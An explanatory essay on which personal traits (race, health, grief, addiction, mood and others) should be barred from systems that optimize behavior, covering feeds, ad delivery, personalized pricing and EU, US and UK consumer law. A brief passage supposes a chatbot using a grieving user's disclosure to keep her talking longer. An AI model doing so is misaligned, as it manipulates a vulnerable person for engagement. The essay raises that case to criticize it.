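# Which user traits should be forbidden inputs to systems that optimize human behavior

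## What does it mean to forbid an input to a system that optimizes behavior?

A behavior-optimizing system is software that picks content, offers, prices or replies for each person to raise a measured response, such as clicks, purchases, time spent or approval. Social media feeds, advertising auctions, some online shops and many chatbots work this way. They predict how each person will respond, and almost any fact about a person can improve the prediction, including facts many people would rather these systems not use, such as race, religion, a diagnosis, a gambling habit, a recent death in the family or an overdrawn account.

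Forbidding an input means preventing a system from using a particular user trait in its decisions. In a small statistical model, this can seem like deleting a column from a spreadsheet. Large feeds and ad platforms often have no column for the trait, so a lawmaker or engineer who wants a ban must first decide whether it applies to the input data, the software's inferences, its decisions, or the results.

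### How the systems work

The *objective* is the quantity that a system's designers want to raise. On the social network X, formerly Twitter, it is a weighted sum. According to the description that X published with its feed's code and updated in May 2026, a model estimates the probability that a user will take each of fifteen actions on a given post, among them liking it, replying, lingering on it, and blocking or reporting its author. The feed then computes

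score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

with positive weights for likes and shares and negative ones for blocks, mutes and reports.

*Features* are the recorded or computed values that a model takes as input. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description from June 2026, lists features such as how often a user opened the app in the last seven days and how much time they spent on one author over the past 84. X's engineers removed every hand-designed feature from their model, which instead uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares, plus some context such as the accounts the user follows. Neither company lists illness, ethnicity or loneliness as an input, though Meta names only some of its signals. Even so, a long record of what someone lingers on may reveal a lot about all three.

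*Training data* are past cases, each pairing a set of features with what the person then did. A training program adjusts the model until its predictions fit those cases. The *live decision* happens when someone opens the app. The model uses current features to score posts, and the highest-scoring posts go to the top of the screen. What the person does next becomes training data, which closes the *feedback loop*. Instagram describes the same loop for its ads, saying that its models get better at predicting an ad's performance as more people view it, react to it or buy through it. If a certain kind of video holds the attention of people who cannot sleep, the feed will send more such videos to people who scroll at 3 a.m., even if no engineer thought about insomnia.

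An ad auction adds money to this. When a slot opens on someone's screen, the eligible ads compete for it, and Meta gives it to the ad with the highest total value. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants. In an example with invented numbers, two ads of equal quality are scored by multiplying each bid by this rate. A shoe shop bids $2 for a click, and the user's predicted chance of clicking is 4 percent, so its score is 0.08. A casino app bids $5 with a predicted chance of 1 percent, so its score is 0.05 and the shoe ad wins. For a user whose history raises the casino estimate to 3 percent, the casino's score rises to 0.15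 and its ad wins, even though nobody has entered "gambles too much" anywhere in the system.

Personalized pricing means setting a price for one person from data about that person, and there the objective is revenue or profit. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, gave a hypothetical example in January 2025: a shop classes a customer as a new parent and puts higher-priced baby thermometers on the first page of her search results. In the fuller version that the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog retells, the shop notices that a parent prefers fast delivery of baby formula, concludes that someone in a rush minds high prices less, and charges more. (Showing a person dearer products is, strictly, a different practice from charging her more for the same one. The same data can drive both.)

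A chatbot can have an objective of this kind too. Users press thumbs up or thumbs down, or choose between two answers, and the developer trains the model to produce replies that people would rate highly. The features are the words of the conversation and whatever the system has stored from earlier ones, and the live decision is the reply. A user who mentions her divorce has disclosed a trait directly. A language model may also change its answers based on traits it has inferred without being told, which is known as implicit personalization.

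### Two layers of ad targeting

Two parties choose who sees an ad, and *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* (Pershan and McCrosky, 2023) describes the choice as two layers. First the advertiser picks an audience, such as women aged 18 to 25 who like gardening. Then the platform's own model picks the people in that audience who are most likely to click, generally using all the data the platform holds. This second layer is usually called delivery.

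A trait can enter the system at either layer. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, used the advertiser's layer to run housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Facebook later settled several lawsuits by no longer letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) bought job ads on Facebook to test how the platform delivers them. They targeted every ad at the same audience and let Facebook choose who in that audience saw it. In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber jobs was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 percent female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75 percent Black. Facebook does not report the race of an ad's viewers, so the researchers built their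 target audience from North Carolina voter records, with white voters from one set of media markets and Black voters from another, and inferred viewers' race from Facebook's location reports.

Two of their other tests help identify the cause. In one, they made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98 percent transparent, so that a human viewer saw a blank white square. Facebook still delivered the ads to different audiences, probably because software had classified the pictures and predicted who would care about them, not because viewers reacted differently. In the other, the same ad with the same targeting reached an audience over 55 percent male on a very low budget and under 45 percent male on a high one, which fits the hypothesis that women cost more to reach. So an advertiser who never thinks about sex can still get a skewed audience because of the ad's picture or its budget.

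A ban that applies only to advertisers' choices now has less effect on who sees an ad than it did in 2016, because advertisers control less of the targeting. Meta sells much of its advertising through Advantage+, an automated suite that brings in more than $75 billion a year, according to PPC Land's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026). Its audience setting treats most of what the advertiser enters as a suggestion. Meta's developer documentation, *Advantage+ audience*, lists a few firm limits, including location, minimum age, language and lists of excluded customers. An advertiser can suggest ages 25 to 35, but the upper age limit stays fixed at 65 and the delivery system may search well beyond the suggested range.

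### Traits, features and proxies

A *trait* is a fact about a person, such as grief, whether or not any system records it. A feature can misrepresent a trait, as when a shop labels someone a new parent because she bought a pram for her sister. A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about a trait and can stand in for it. Pershan and McCrosky use the example of hair length. If a system records only its users' hair length, and short-haired users click more on some ad, it will show that ad mostly to men without having recorded anyone's sex. *Profiling* is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

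Three partly overlapping groups of traits recur in law and policy. A *protected attribute* is a trait on which discrimination law restricts decisions, such as race, sex or religion. *Special category data* are the sensitive data listed in Article 9(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, including data about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. A *vulnerability trait* is a lasting or temporary condition that makes a person easier to exploit, such as addiction, grief or financial distress. Religion belongs to the first two groups, while sex is a protected attribute but falls outside Article 9(1). Being in debt usually belongs to neither of these groups, although it may be the trait most useful to a predatory lender.

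Discrimination law also distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when a lender charges a woman more than a man with the same finances because she is a woman. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification. A minimum height for a job has this effect if it excludes far more women than men and the work does not require tall people. The lumber ads don't fit neatly into either category, because the advertiser did not target either sex but the delivery model may in effect have sorted people by sex.

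### Four kinds of ban

An *input ban* forbids giving a trait to a system. An *inference ban* forbids working out the trait. A *use ban* forbids letting the trait influence a decision, and an *effect ban* forbids producing a given result for people who have it. The example of a retailer detecting a customer's pregnancy shows how much these rules differ.

Duhigg (2012) reported in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* that the US retailer Target did this in the 2000s. Women who joined its baby-shower registry had disclosed their due dates. Andrew Pole, a Target statistician, studied how their shopping changed as the date approached. He found that they bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and more calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. He used purchases of about 25 such products to give each shopper a pregnancy score and estimate her due date. Pole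 ran the model on every regular female shopper in the national database and produced a list of tens of thousands of women, and Target sent coupons to women on the list. Some reacted badly, so the marketers began to print lawn mowers next to the diapers to make the baby offers look random. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate but declined to identify which, so the details rest on his sources, though the case works as an illustration even if some are wrong.

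Banning pregnancy as an input would have done little to stop Target from predicting which shoppers were pregnant. Target had no pregnancy field for shoppers outside its baby registry, so it scored them on purchases such as lotion and zinc. The ban would have mattered only if it covered training data, because Target statistician Andrew Pole needed the registry's due dates to link purchases to pregnancy.

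An inference ban would have made the score, the due-date estimate and the list all illegal. Target could still have trained a model to predict who redeems which coupon. Such a model would link buying unscented lotion and zinc to redeeming coupons for diapers, and Target could use it to select those shoppers for the mailing without ever producing a number labeled "pregnancy". The drafter of the ban should decide beforehand whether such a model has inferred pregnancy.

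A use ban lets the company keep the score but restricts what it does with it. Target could have gone on counting pregnant shoppers to decide how many cribs to order, but could not have let pregnancy determine who received which coupons. On a strict reading, the ban also covers the coupon-only model, because pregnancy affects what people buy, which in turn affects the coupons they are sent. But the same reading may also prohibit sending a diaper coupon to a woman who bought diapers last week, which few people would want to outlaw.

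An effect ban concerns who ends up with what. For example, it might require that pregnant shoppers pay no more than others for the same goods. Target's coupons would probably comply because they lower prices, so the company could keep its score. But checking compliance requires knowing which shoppers are pregnant. The lawn mower ads would not have helped Target comply with any of the four rules, because they changed what the women noticed but not how Target chose the recipients.

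Effect rules are not hypothetical. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to reduce skew in the delivery of housing ads. As Imana and colleagues set out, the settlement compares two figures for each group: its share of the impressions (single showings) of the ad, or delivery ratio, and its share of all ad impressions that the ad's eligible audience received in the previous 30 days, or eligible ratio. The gap between them is

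variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

summed over the groups. If the eligible ratio is half men and half women, and 60 percent of an ad's impressions go to women, the variance is 0.1: a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep the variance by sex below 10 percent in 91.7 percent of ads, and the variance by race below 10 percent in 81 percent. To measure race, Meta estimates it from surname and ZIP code. A strict inference ban on race would have made this effect ban impossible to run in the form that the parties agreed.

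### What a complete ban names

"Do not use pregnancy" is too vague to follow. A complete ban specifies a trait, a system, a purpose and a stage. The definition of the trait should settle whether pregnancy includes trying to conceive or a recent miscarriage. The system matters because Target could use the same pregnancy score to forecast how much stock it needs and to decide who gets coupons, with very different consequences for the shopper.

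Purpose matters because the same processing can protect people or exploit them. *Personalization and Youth Online* (Hales and Hawkins, 2026) compares a learning platform that tracks finished lessons to choose the next exercise with a social network that tracks every scroll and pause to keep a child on the site. It also cites platforms that apply stricter content filters when they identify a user as a minor. A flat ban on age as an input would disable those filters. Some existing rules start from the purpose and define the data broadly. For example, a bill that New York City's council passed in November 2026 singles out no trait and prohibits using customers' personal data to charge them different amounts for the same product (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*).

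A ban can apply at collection, training or the live decision. A ban at collection means the shop never holds the due dates. A ban at training lets the shop hold them, for instance to run the registry, but not fit a model to them. A ban at the live decision requires only that the shop score each customer without them, which Pole's model already did. After he trained it, Target could have deleted every due date on file without changing the scores.

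A rule with all four parts might forbid a retailer from using a shopper's pregnancy, recorded or inferred, to choose which offers she receives, either when training the model that chooses them or when running it. The retailer could still use pregnancy data to forecast demand for cribs, and a pharmacy's software could still use it to warn her against taking a medicine.

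## What could make a trait unfit to be used?

Lawmakers and scholars have four main reasons for keeping a trait out of a system's decisions. Using the trait may discriminate, breach privacy, help to manipulate the person, or let a seller profit from the person's mistakes. These reasons often apply to different traits. Race is the standard example for discrimination, while a teenager's bad mood worries people who study manipulation but isn't listed in any discrimination law.

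### Discrimination

Nobody chooses their race, sex or year of birth, so it seems unfair to make someone a worse offer because of these traits. A separate argument is that employers, landlords and banks shut some groups out for generations, and a system trained on past behavior may continue that pattern. This history explains why the law treats race differently from eye color, although people choose neither.

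Most legislatures accept some version of this ground, but they disagree about which traits it covers. *Reconsidering discrimination grounds in the data economy* (Custers, 2023) compared the constitutions of the EU's member states and found that about half prohibit discrimination by wealth or social status. The lists also grow over time. Portugal added sexual orientation in 2004, Sweden in 2011 and the Netherlands in 2023.

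Neither argument fully explains which traits the law protects. It protects religion, which people can change, but not shoe size, which they can't. Behavior-optimizing systems raise a bigger problem because they sort people into groups with no legal history. Custers says that discrimination law does not cover dog owners, sad teens, video gamers, single parents or gamblers. He also describes the Princeton Review, a US tutoring company whose online prices depended on where the customer lived. Customers with an Asian background were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price. Discrimination law can apply to that practice because ethnicity is protected and location acted as a proxy for it. If the company had instead charged more to parents who were panicking about an exam, it might not have harmed any protected group.

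### Privacy

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. In her theory of contextual integrity, each part of social life has its own norms about who may share what with whom. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes a flow by five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the conditions on sharing it. A patient who confides in her doctor about a miscarriage has lost no privacy. If the clinic passes the same fact to an advertiser, it breaks the norm because the recipient and the conditions have changed.

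Under this theory, people can share information without losing privacy. Tenants show landlords their finances, for example, and nobody considers this a breach. But a notice and a consent button don't make every flow of information acceptable. For someone drafting a ban, this means no trait is unfit in itself. Target's baby registry could properly use a due date to run a gift list, but using those dates to find pregnant women who had not told Target they were pregnant is much harder to defend.

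Nissenbaum acknowledges a weakness in her theory of contextual integrity (CI). Mouse clicks, motion-sensor readings and bare GPS coordinates seem to have no meaning when a company collects them, so no social norm governs them and they "escape CI's privacy norms entirely". Feeds use exactly this kind of data. If a model infers from pauses and late-night scrolling that someone is depressed, nobody has betrayed a confidence, and it is hard to identify which flow of information was inappropriate.

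### Manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion openly offers reasons and coercion openly removes acceptable options, while a manipulator exploits a weakness without the person noticing. On this account, manipulation harms autonomy, the ability to act for reasons that one could recognize and endorse as one's own. The harm does not depend on the outcome, so a person can be manipulated into buying something they would have bought anyway.

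Traits matter here because a manipulator needs to know a person's weaknesses. Susser and colleagues' clearest example comes from a leaked Facebook document that an Australian newspaper reported on in May 2017. According to the newspaper, Facebook could detect when users as young as 14 felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", and the document described how advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was not for targeting ads. Susser and colleagues have no doubt that targeting people this way is manipulative, but they leave open whether Facebook did it.

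They are more lenient towards Uber, which told drivers who tried to log off that they were, say, $10 short of some arbitrary earnings figure. Drivers could see what the company was doing, and the messages were not closely targeted. But they write that it would raise a worry about manipulation if Uber secretly timed the messages to the days when a driver's bills fell due. Adding a vulnerability trait and some concealment is enough to change their judgment.

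The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there, and that this is enough to keep the influence from being hidden. It would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the pictures, hoping that smokers would drink instead.

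That reply seems right about cigarettes, but automated systems raise a harder problem. This account requires the hiding to be intentional, and an engineer who sets a feed to maximize time spent may have no intention about sad teenagers. The model may simply learn that they watch longer. Susser and colleagues partly address this by judging practices, treating a strategy as suspect if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation. A company that keeps such a feed running after its own staff have found the effect would have little excuse. Open exploitation is still a gap, since a lender whose ad reads "Broke until Friday?" hides very little.

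### Profiting from mistakes

How much a customer will pay depends partly on her tastes and budget, and partly on what she believes about the product. Oren Bar-Gill, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, argues that the effects of personalized pricing depend on which of these the seller uses. When sellers base prices on people's preferences, consumers pay more, but buyers and sellers together gain more. Basing prices on people's overestimates of the product hurts consumers even more and may reduce the combined gain.

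An example with invented numbers shows why. A warranty costs a shop $30 to provide, and the shop sells it to everyone for $50. Two customers each think it is worth $40 to them, so neither buys. One is right, but the other overestimates how often the machine breaks, and the warranty is worth only $20 to him. The shop then learns what each will pay and offers both a price of $38. The well-informed customer gains $2 and the shop gains $8 from a sale that would not otherwise have happened. The mistaken customer pays $38 for something worth $20 and loses $18. The shop gains $8 from him, so he and the shop together are $10 worse off than with no sale.

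The same reasoning applies to which products people see. In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) conclude that tailoring prices and products is generally good for informed, rational consumers and often bad for others, who may buy ineffective baldness cures or pointless insurance. They expect that algorithms will often, though not always, reduce race and sex discrimination in consumer markets, and they want policymakers to look beyond those two traits to gaps in information and reasoning. Bar-Gill and Sunstein's 2025 book, *Algorithmic Harm*, gives unrealistic optimism and a focus on the short term as examples of the relevant biases.

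This ground explains better than the others why some personalized prices seem fine and others outrageous. Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024) quotes Bar-Gill on the difference between a buyer who pays more because he is richer or likes the product more and one who pays more because he has a greater cognitive bias. But a seller usually sees only that someone will pay $38, not why. To enforce a ban, a regulator would need to estimate what each person would pay if well informed. That may require a file on people's biases, which is what a manipulator would want. Reasonable people also disagree about which choices are mistakes, such as paying $200 for sneakers because a footballer wears them.

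Bar-Gill and colleagues suggest that the seller's code limit how much worse uninformed consumers may fare than informed ones. This would be an effect ban, and it would also require some way to tell the two groups apart. In *Algorithmic Harm*, a June 2026 reply to critics of their book of the same title, Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026) discuss feasibility problems with their preferred approaches, the benefits of personalization, and the drawbacks of forbidding it.

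### The case against bans

A ban may harm the people it is meant to protect. Someone with diabetes may be glad to learn of a product that suits her condition, but a system that must ignore health cannot pick it out for her. Hales and Hawkins make a similar point about children. Children are easier to influence because they are still developing, but for the same reason they can gain more than adults from lessons pitched at their level. Games can also use age to match young players with others about their age, and personalized advertising pays for many services that young people use for free.

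A ban can also take away a discount. The well-informed customer in the warranty example gets hers only because the shop has worked out that $50 is too much for her. Under a one-price rule, she would not buy the warranty. According to Harvard Magazine, Bar-Gill considers some price adjustments reasonable because they let more people buy at a price that fits how they value the item and what they can afford. But a customer willing to pay $80 is better off with a single price of $50 than with a personalized price of $78. Whether customers as a whole lose from a ban depends on how many would have paid less without it and how many would have paid more. A seller who detects that a customer is poor may also raise the price, for example if the customer has no car and only one shop nearby.

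Banning all uses of a trait can also block protective ones, such as content filters that depend on age. A betting app barred from detecting addiction will keep sending bonus offers to addicts, and a feed barred from detecting despair cannot offer a helpline in response to it. Banning only certain uses avoids this problem, but the company must then detect and store the trait, and its sales team may be able to retrieve it with a single database query.

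In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues that the categories of sensitive data are arbitrary and blurry, and that ordinary data reveal most of what they cover. If the law also protects any data from which someone could infer a sensitive trait, nearly all personal data become sensitive and most organizations are breaking the law. He would regulate according to harm and risk instead.

This is a strong argument against treating certain data as dangerous wherever they turn up. It is weaker against a rule such as "do not use health to set prices", which already concerns how the data are used. A pure harm standard is also hard to apply because someone has to show the harm, and Susser and colleagues warn that evidence of how an influence affected a particular person may be impossible to get. By contrast, an engineer can follow a rule about a named trait before anyone has been hurt.

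### Does the group gain?

Removing a trait can also make predictions worse for the people who have it, and this can be measured. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose that a model should use a group trait only if every group that reports it gets more accurate predictions in return. Their test compares a personalized model, trained with the trait, with a generic model trained without it. Write R for a model's error rate among the members of one group. For every group, two conditions must hold:

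R(generic) − R(personalized, own group) ≥ 0

R(personalized, any other group) − R(personalized, own group) ≥ 0

Under the first condition, no group does worse than it would if the model ignored the trait. Under the second, no group would get better predictions by lying about its membership. Checking both conditions requires one additional model and statistical tests on data that neither model has seen. With six groups, the first condition requires six comparisons and the second requires 30.

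Many models become less accurate for some groups when they are given the traits that define those groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnea, a breathing disorder. Adding each person's sex and age group lowered the overall error on the training data from 20.4 to 19.4 percent. For women under 30, the error fell from 38.1 to 26.8 percent, so a ban on using sex and age would have hurt them. But the error rose from 19.3 to 21.9 percent for women over 60 and from 23.9 to 26.7 percent for men under 30. The same pattern appeared in the test data.

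They show how this happens with a smaller, made-up example. Of 101 patients, all 25 young men and all 25 old women have a disease, while none of the 24 young women or 27 old men do. A generic model predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. The personalized model can only add one amount to the risk score for being young and another for being female. At best, it classifies everyone correctly except the 24 young women, all of whom it predicts are ill. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but the generic model had classified all the young women correctly.

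In four of six clinical datasets, the usual type of medical risk model significantly failed at least one group on error rate. In a model predicting deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, using race and sex made predictions significantly worse for Black men and for men whose race was recorded as "other". Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that clinical models should include race only when there is evidence that it helps. They would still collect race data to check how well a model works for each group.

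The test assumes that people want accurate predictions about themselves, which is reasonable in a hospital but not in a casino app. If the app learns who is addicted to gambling, it can better predict which users will respond to a bonus, so addicts would "gain" on this measure while losing their savings. Applying the test to a system that optimizes behavior would require replacing accuracy with something the group cares about, such as the prices its members pay or the money they lose. Gambling addiction would then probably fail the test as an input for choosing bonuses but pass as an input for blocking them. Passing shows only that the group gains on average, and Suriyakumar and colleagues describe their conditions as a minimum, not as a substitute for consent.

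### Thirteen traits

The table rates each of the four grounds as a reason to forbid systems from using a trait to raise sales, prices or time spent. "Strong" means a good reason, and "weak" means little or no reason. The last column gives a use of the trait that could help the person. The ratings are judgments, and many could change in a different setting.

| Trait | Discrimination | Privacy | Manipulation | Profiting from mistakes | Helpful use |
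|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Strong | Strong if inferred | Weak | Weak | Checking a system for bias |
| Sex | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Medical screening |
| Age | Medium: many age rules are lawful | Weak | Strong for children | Strong for children | Content filters |
| Health | Strong where it counts as disability | Strong | Strong | Strong: useless cures | Suitable treatments |
| Pregnancy | Strong | Strong | Medium | Medium: new parents know less | Medicine warnings |
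| Addiction | Weak: often excluded | Strong | Strong | Strong | Blocking betting ads |
| Grief | Weak | Strong | Strong | Medium | Muting painful reminders |
| Loneliness | Weak | Strong if inferred | Strong | Medium | Suggesting local groups |
| Financial distress | Medium: some laws cover wealth | Strong | Strong | Strong for costly credit | Hardship discounts |
| Current mood | Weak | Strong if inferred | Strong | Strong | Offering a helpline |
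| Cognitive decline | Strong where it counts as disability | Strong | Strong | Strong | Delaying large payments |
| Price sensitivity | Weak | Weak | Weak | Depends on its cause | Discounts |
| Measured susceptibility to persuasion | Weak | Medium | Strong | Strong | Turning off sales pressure |

Race and current mood can be unfit for use for different reasons. Charging customers more because of their race is discrimination, even if they are well informed and the shop hides nothing and exploits no mistake. A shop that charges all confused customers more, whatever their race, exploits their confusion but may still treat the groups protected by discrimination law equally.

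Manipulation can also occur without the user making a mistake, and vice versa. If an app waits until a girl feels worthless and then shows her a fairly priced jacket that she would have bought anyway, she has lost no money, and there is little to object to on Bar-Gill's account. On Susser and colleagues' account, the app has still interfered with how she made up her mind. The "Broke until Friday?" ad is open about its audience, but it may well profit from borrowers who think too little about next month.

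Whether a system may use a person's grief depends largely on how the system got the information. A user who tells a chatbot that her father has died presumably wants the reply to take account of it, so the privacy ground allows the chatbot to use the fact. But this doesn't justify using it to keep her talking for another hour. Whether a system may use price sensitivity depends on its cause. A customer may accept a high price because she is rich, or because she doesn't know that the shop next door charges half as much. Bar-Gill has a reason to object only in the second case.

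No discrimination statute in the EU, Britain or the United States lists grief, loneliness, current mood, price sensitivity or susceptibility to persuasion. Severe grief or loneliness might be covered if it became a disabling illness. Addiction is covered inconsistently. The Americans with Disabilities Act expressly excludes compulsive gambling, and British rules exclude most addictions to alcohol, nicotine and drugs. Financial distress is partly covered at best, by the constitutions that mention wealth. Consumer law has its own tests of vulnerability, which can protect some of these people without treating them as a protected group.

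## When does the law treat a consumer as vulnerable?

Consumer law's tests of vulnerability start from an imaginary shopper who needs little protection.

### The average consumer

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 governs how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale. Under its general clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the economic behavior of the *average consumer*, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A practice distorts behavior if it impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and so leads her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. The girl who buys a jacket at a low moment, but would have bought it anyway, can complain of manipulation but probably has no claim under this clause.

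The EU's Court of Justice adopted the average consumer as its standard in 1998, in a case about German egg boxes. The label read "six-grain", but the six cereals made up only 60 percent of the hens' feed. The court told national judges to work out what an average consumer would expect from such a label, and said they could usually do this without a survey.

That method suits egg boxes because every shopper sees the same box, but behavior-optimizing systems show different things to different people. If an ad works only on the one viewer in fifty who has not slept, it passes because the average consumer ignores it.

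### The exception for vulnerable groups

Article 5(3) of the directive lets a court judge a practice by its effect on the average member of a vulnerable group instead of the average consumer. The practice must be likely to distort the behavior only of that group, which must be clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The trader must also have been able to foresee this. Suppose a shop advertises a useless pill as a cure for forgetfulness. Most adults don't believe the ad, but people with early dementia buy the pill, as the seller could easily have foreseen. A court would consider how an average person with early dementia responds, and would probably find the ad unfair.

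Under the foreseeability condition, traders are not responsible for every misunderstanding. The European Commission's guidance on the directive has given the example of a few consumers who believe that spaghetti bolognese comes from Bologna.

The list leaves gaps. For example, a recent widow and a man behind on his rent are neither infirm nor, in the ordinary sense, credulous. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission tried to close these gaps by interpreting the list as open-ended. It described vulnerability as dynamic and situational, so a person can be vulnerable in one setting but not in another. In one of its examples, a trader works out that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional ads accordingly. In another, a lender knows that a bank has turned someone away for failing to pay and targets him with offers that exploit his financial situation. The Commission also suggested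 that a court could judge a highly personalized practice from the viewpoint of the one person who received it.

A test of the individual consumer suits an ad auction much better than a test of groups. But guidance does not bind courts, and a trader's lawyer can reply that the directive lists infirmity, age and credulity, not debt or sadness. Article 9(c), a separate provision on aggressive practices, does cover a trader who exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment, but it protects the widow only if the trader knows about the death.

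### The American and British tests

In the United States, the FTC applies two tests. Under its 1983 policy on deception, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, on a point that matters to their choice. If a seller targets a specific audience, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that audience. Its example is a company that markets a cure to the terminally ill, who may be especially ready to believe exaggerated claims. The same rule can also raise the standard, since the FTC would judge a drug ad aimed at doctors by what doctors know. (Americans have their own version of the bolognese example. In 1963 the FTC remarked that a few misguided souls may believe all Danish pastry is made in Denmark.)

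This rule applies when a group is targeted, so it matters who did the targeting. An advertiser that selects cancer patients has plainly targeted them. If it selects "adults" and the platform's delivery model directs the ad to cancer patients, the advertiser can say that it targeted no one in particular. The 1983 policy predates such models and doesn't settle whether the rule applies in that case.

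Since 1994, the statute behind the FTC's unfairness test has defined an unfair practice as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The test names no vulnerable group, but vulnerability can affect whether an injury is reasonably avoidable. Most people can avoid a harmful offer by declining it, but someone with a compulsion may not be able to. The FTC's 1980 policy statement also covers undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, with fake cancer cures as an example. Under that statement, emotional harm ordinarily does not count as substantial injury, so it is hard to apply the test to a feed that makes users miserable without costing them money.

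Britain has gone furthest in rewriting the list of causes of vulnerability. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025, keeps the average consumer standard and the foreseeability condition. But its non-exhaustive list of causes now includes a person's age, health, credulity and "the circumstances they are in". The widow and the tenant could both point to their circumstances, though they would still have to show that the trader could have foreseen the vulnerability of people like them.

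### Is everyone vulnerable online?

All these tests divide the public into a competent majority and some weaker groups. *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) argues that this division makes little sense online, because vulnerability can lie dormant until a person's surroundings trigger it. A lonely man, for example, may be open to flattery for years without meeting anyone who flatters him to sell him something. A platform controls its users' surroundings. It watches each user over time, and it can change what each one sees and test which message works on whom and at what hour. It can therefore find a weak moment in almost anybody, including people who would pass as average consumers in a shop. The paper calls this *digital vulnerability* and treats it as the normal condition of people who buy things online. It therefore argues that firms, which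 hold the data, should more often have to prove that a practice is fair.

More recently, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, traced manipulative and addictive design to the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement. On that view, a system that maximizes clicks and has data on who clicks when can be expected to exploit consumers.

A serious objection to treating every consumer as vulnerable is that the test works by lowering the standard for some people and leaving it unchanged for others. If everyone is vulnerable, a man with dementia has no better claim than a law professor who shops at midnight. Knowing that all users are vulnerable also doesn't help engineers decide which feature to remove. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) raised a related complaint, that redefining the average consumer would create vague standards and upend settled principles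 of EU law.

If most people are easier to influence than the law assumes, lawmakers can correct that assumption and keep "vulnerable" for those who need extra protection. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European umbrella group for consumer organizations, recommends updating the definition of the average consumer. A draft definition from the Dutch consumer regulator ACM, quoted by Conventus Law, describes consumers as having "limited time and cognitive bandwidth" and often relying on mental shortcuts. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Public consultation* response offers a similar compromise. It accepts that all consumers may be vulnerable at times but singles out groups such as children and the elderly for targeted protection.

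In *Compass Banca*, a 2024 case about an Italian lender that sold unrelated insurance alongside its loans, an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the concept of the average consumer should reflect the known limits of human reasoning. The Court kept its standard of a well-informed, observant and circumspect consumer, but accepted that cognitive biases can impair that consumer's decisions. In a case note, Hinrichs connects the Italian court's question to scholars' growing criticism of the average consumer concept.

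### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, comes closer to an outright ban. It prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system only if the system exploits certain vulnerabilities and thereby causes serious harm.

The vulnerability must come from age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The act's preamble mentions people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. The Commission's 2025 guidelines add that temporary conditions such as unemployment or heavy debt may count. They exclude loneliness and "grievances" (apparently meaning grief) because anyone may experience them, whatever their social or economic position. Gambling addiction counts only if it amounts to a disability, which the act's borrowed definition limits to long-term impairments.

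Next, the system must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behavior. Because the effect alone is enough, Article 5(1)(b) can cover software that learns from clicks, in cases like the casino ad in the auction example, where no employee needed to intend anything.

Finally, the distortion must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial and can build up over time. Months of losses at a betting site might qualify if the article covers the bettor's condition, but one overpriced baby thermometer would not.

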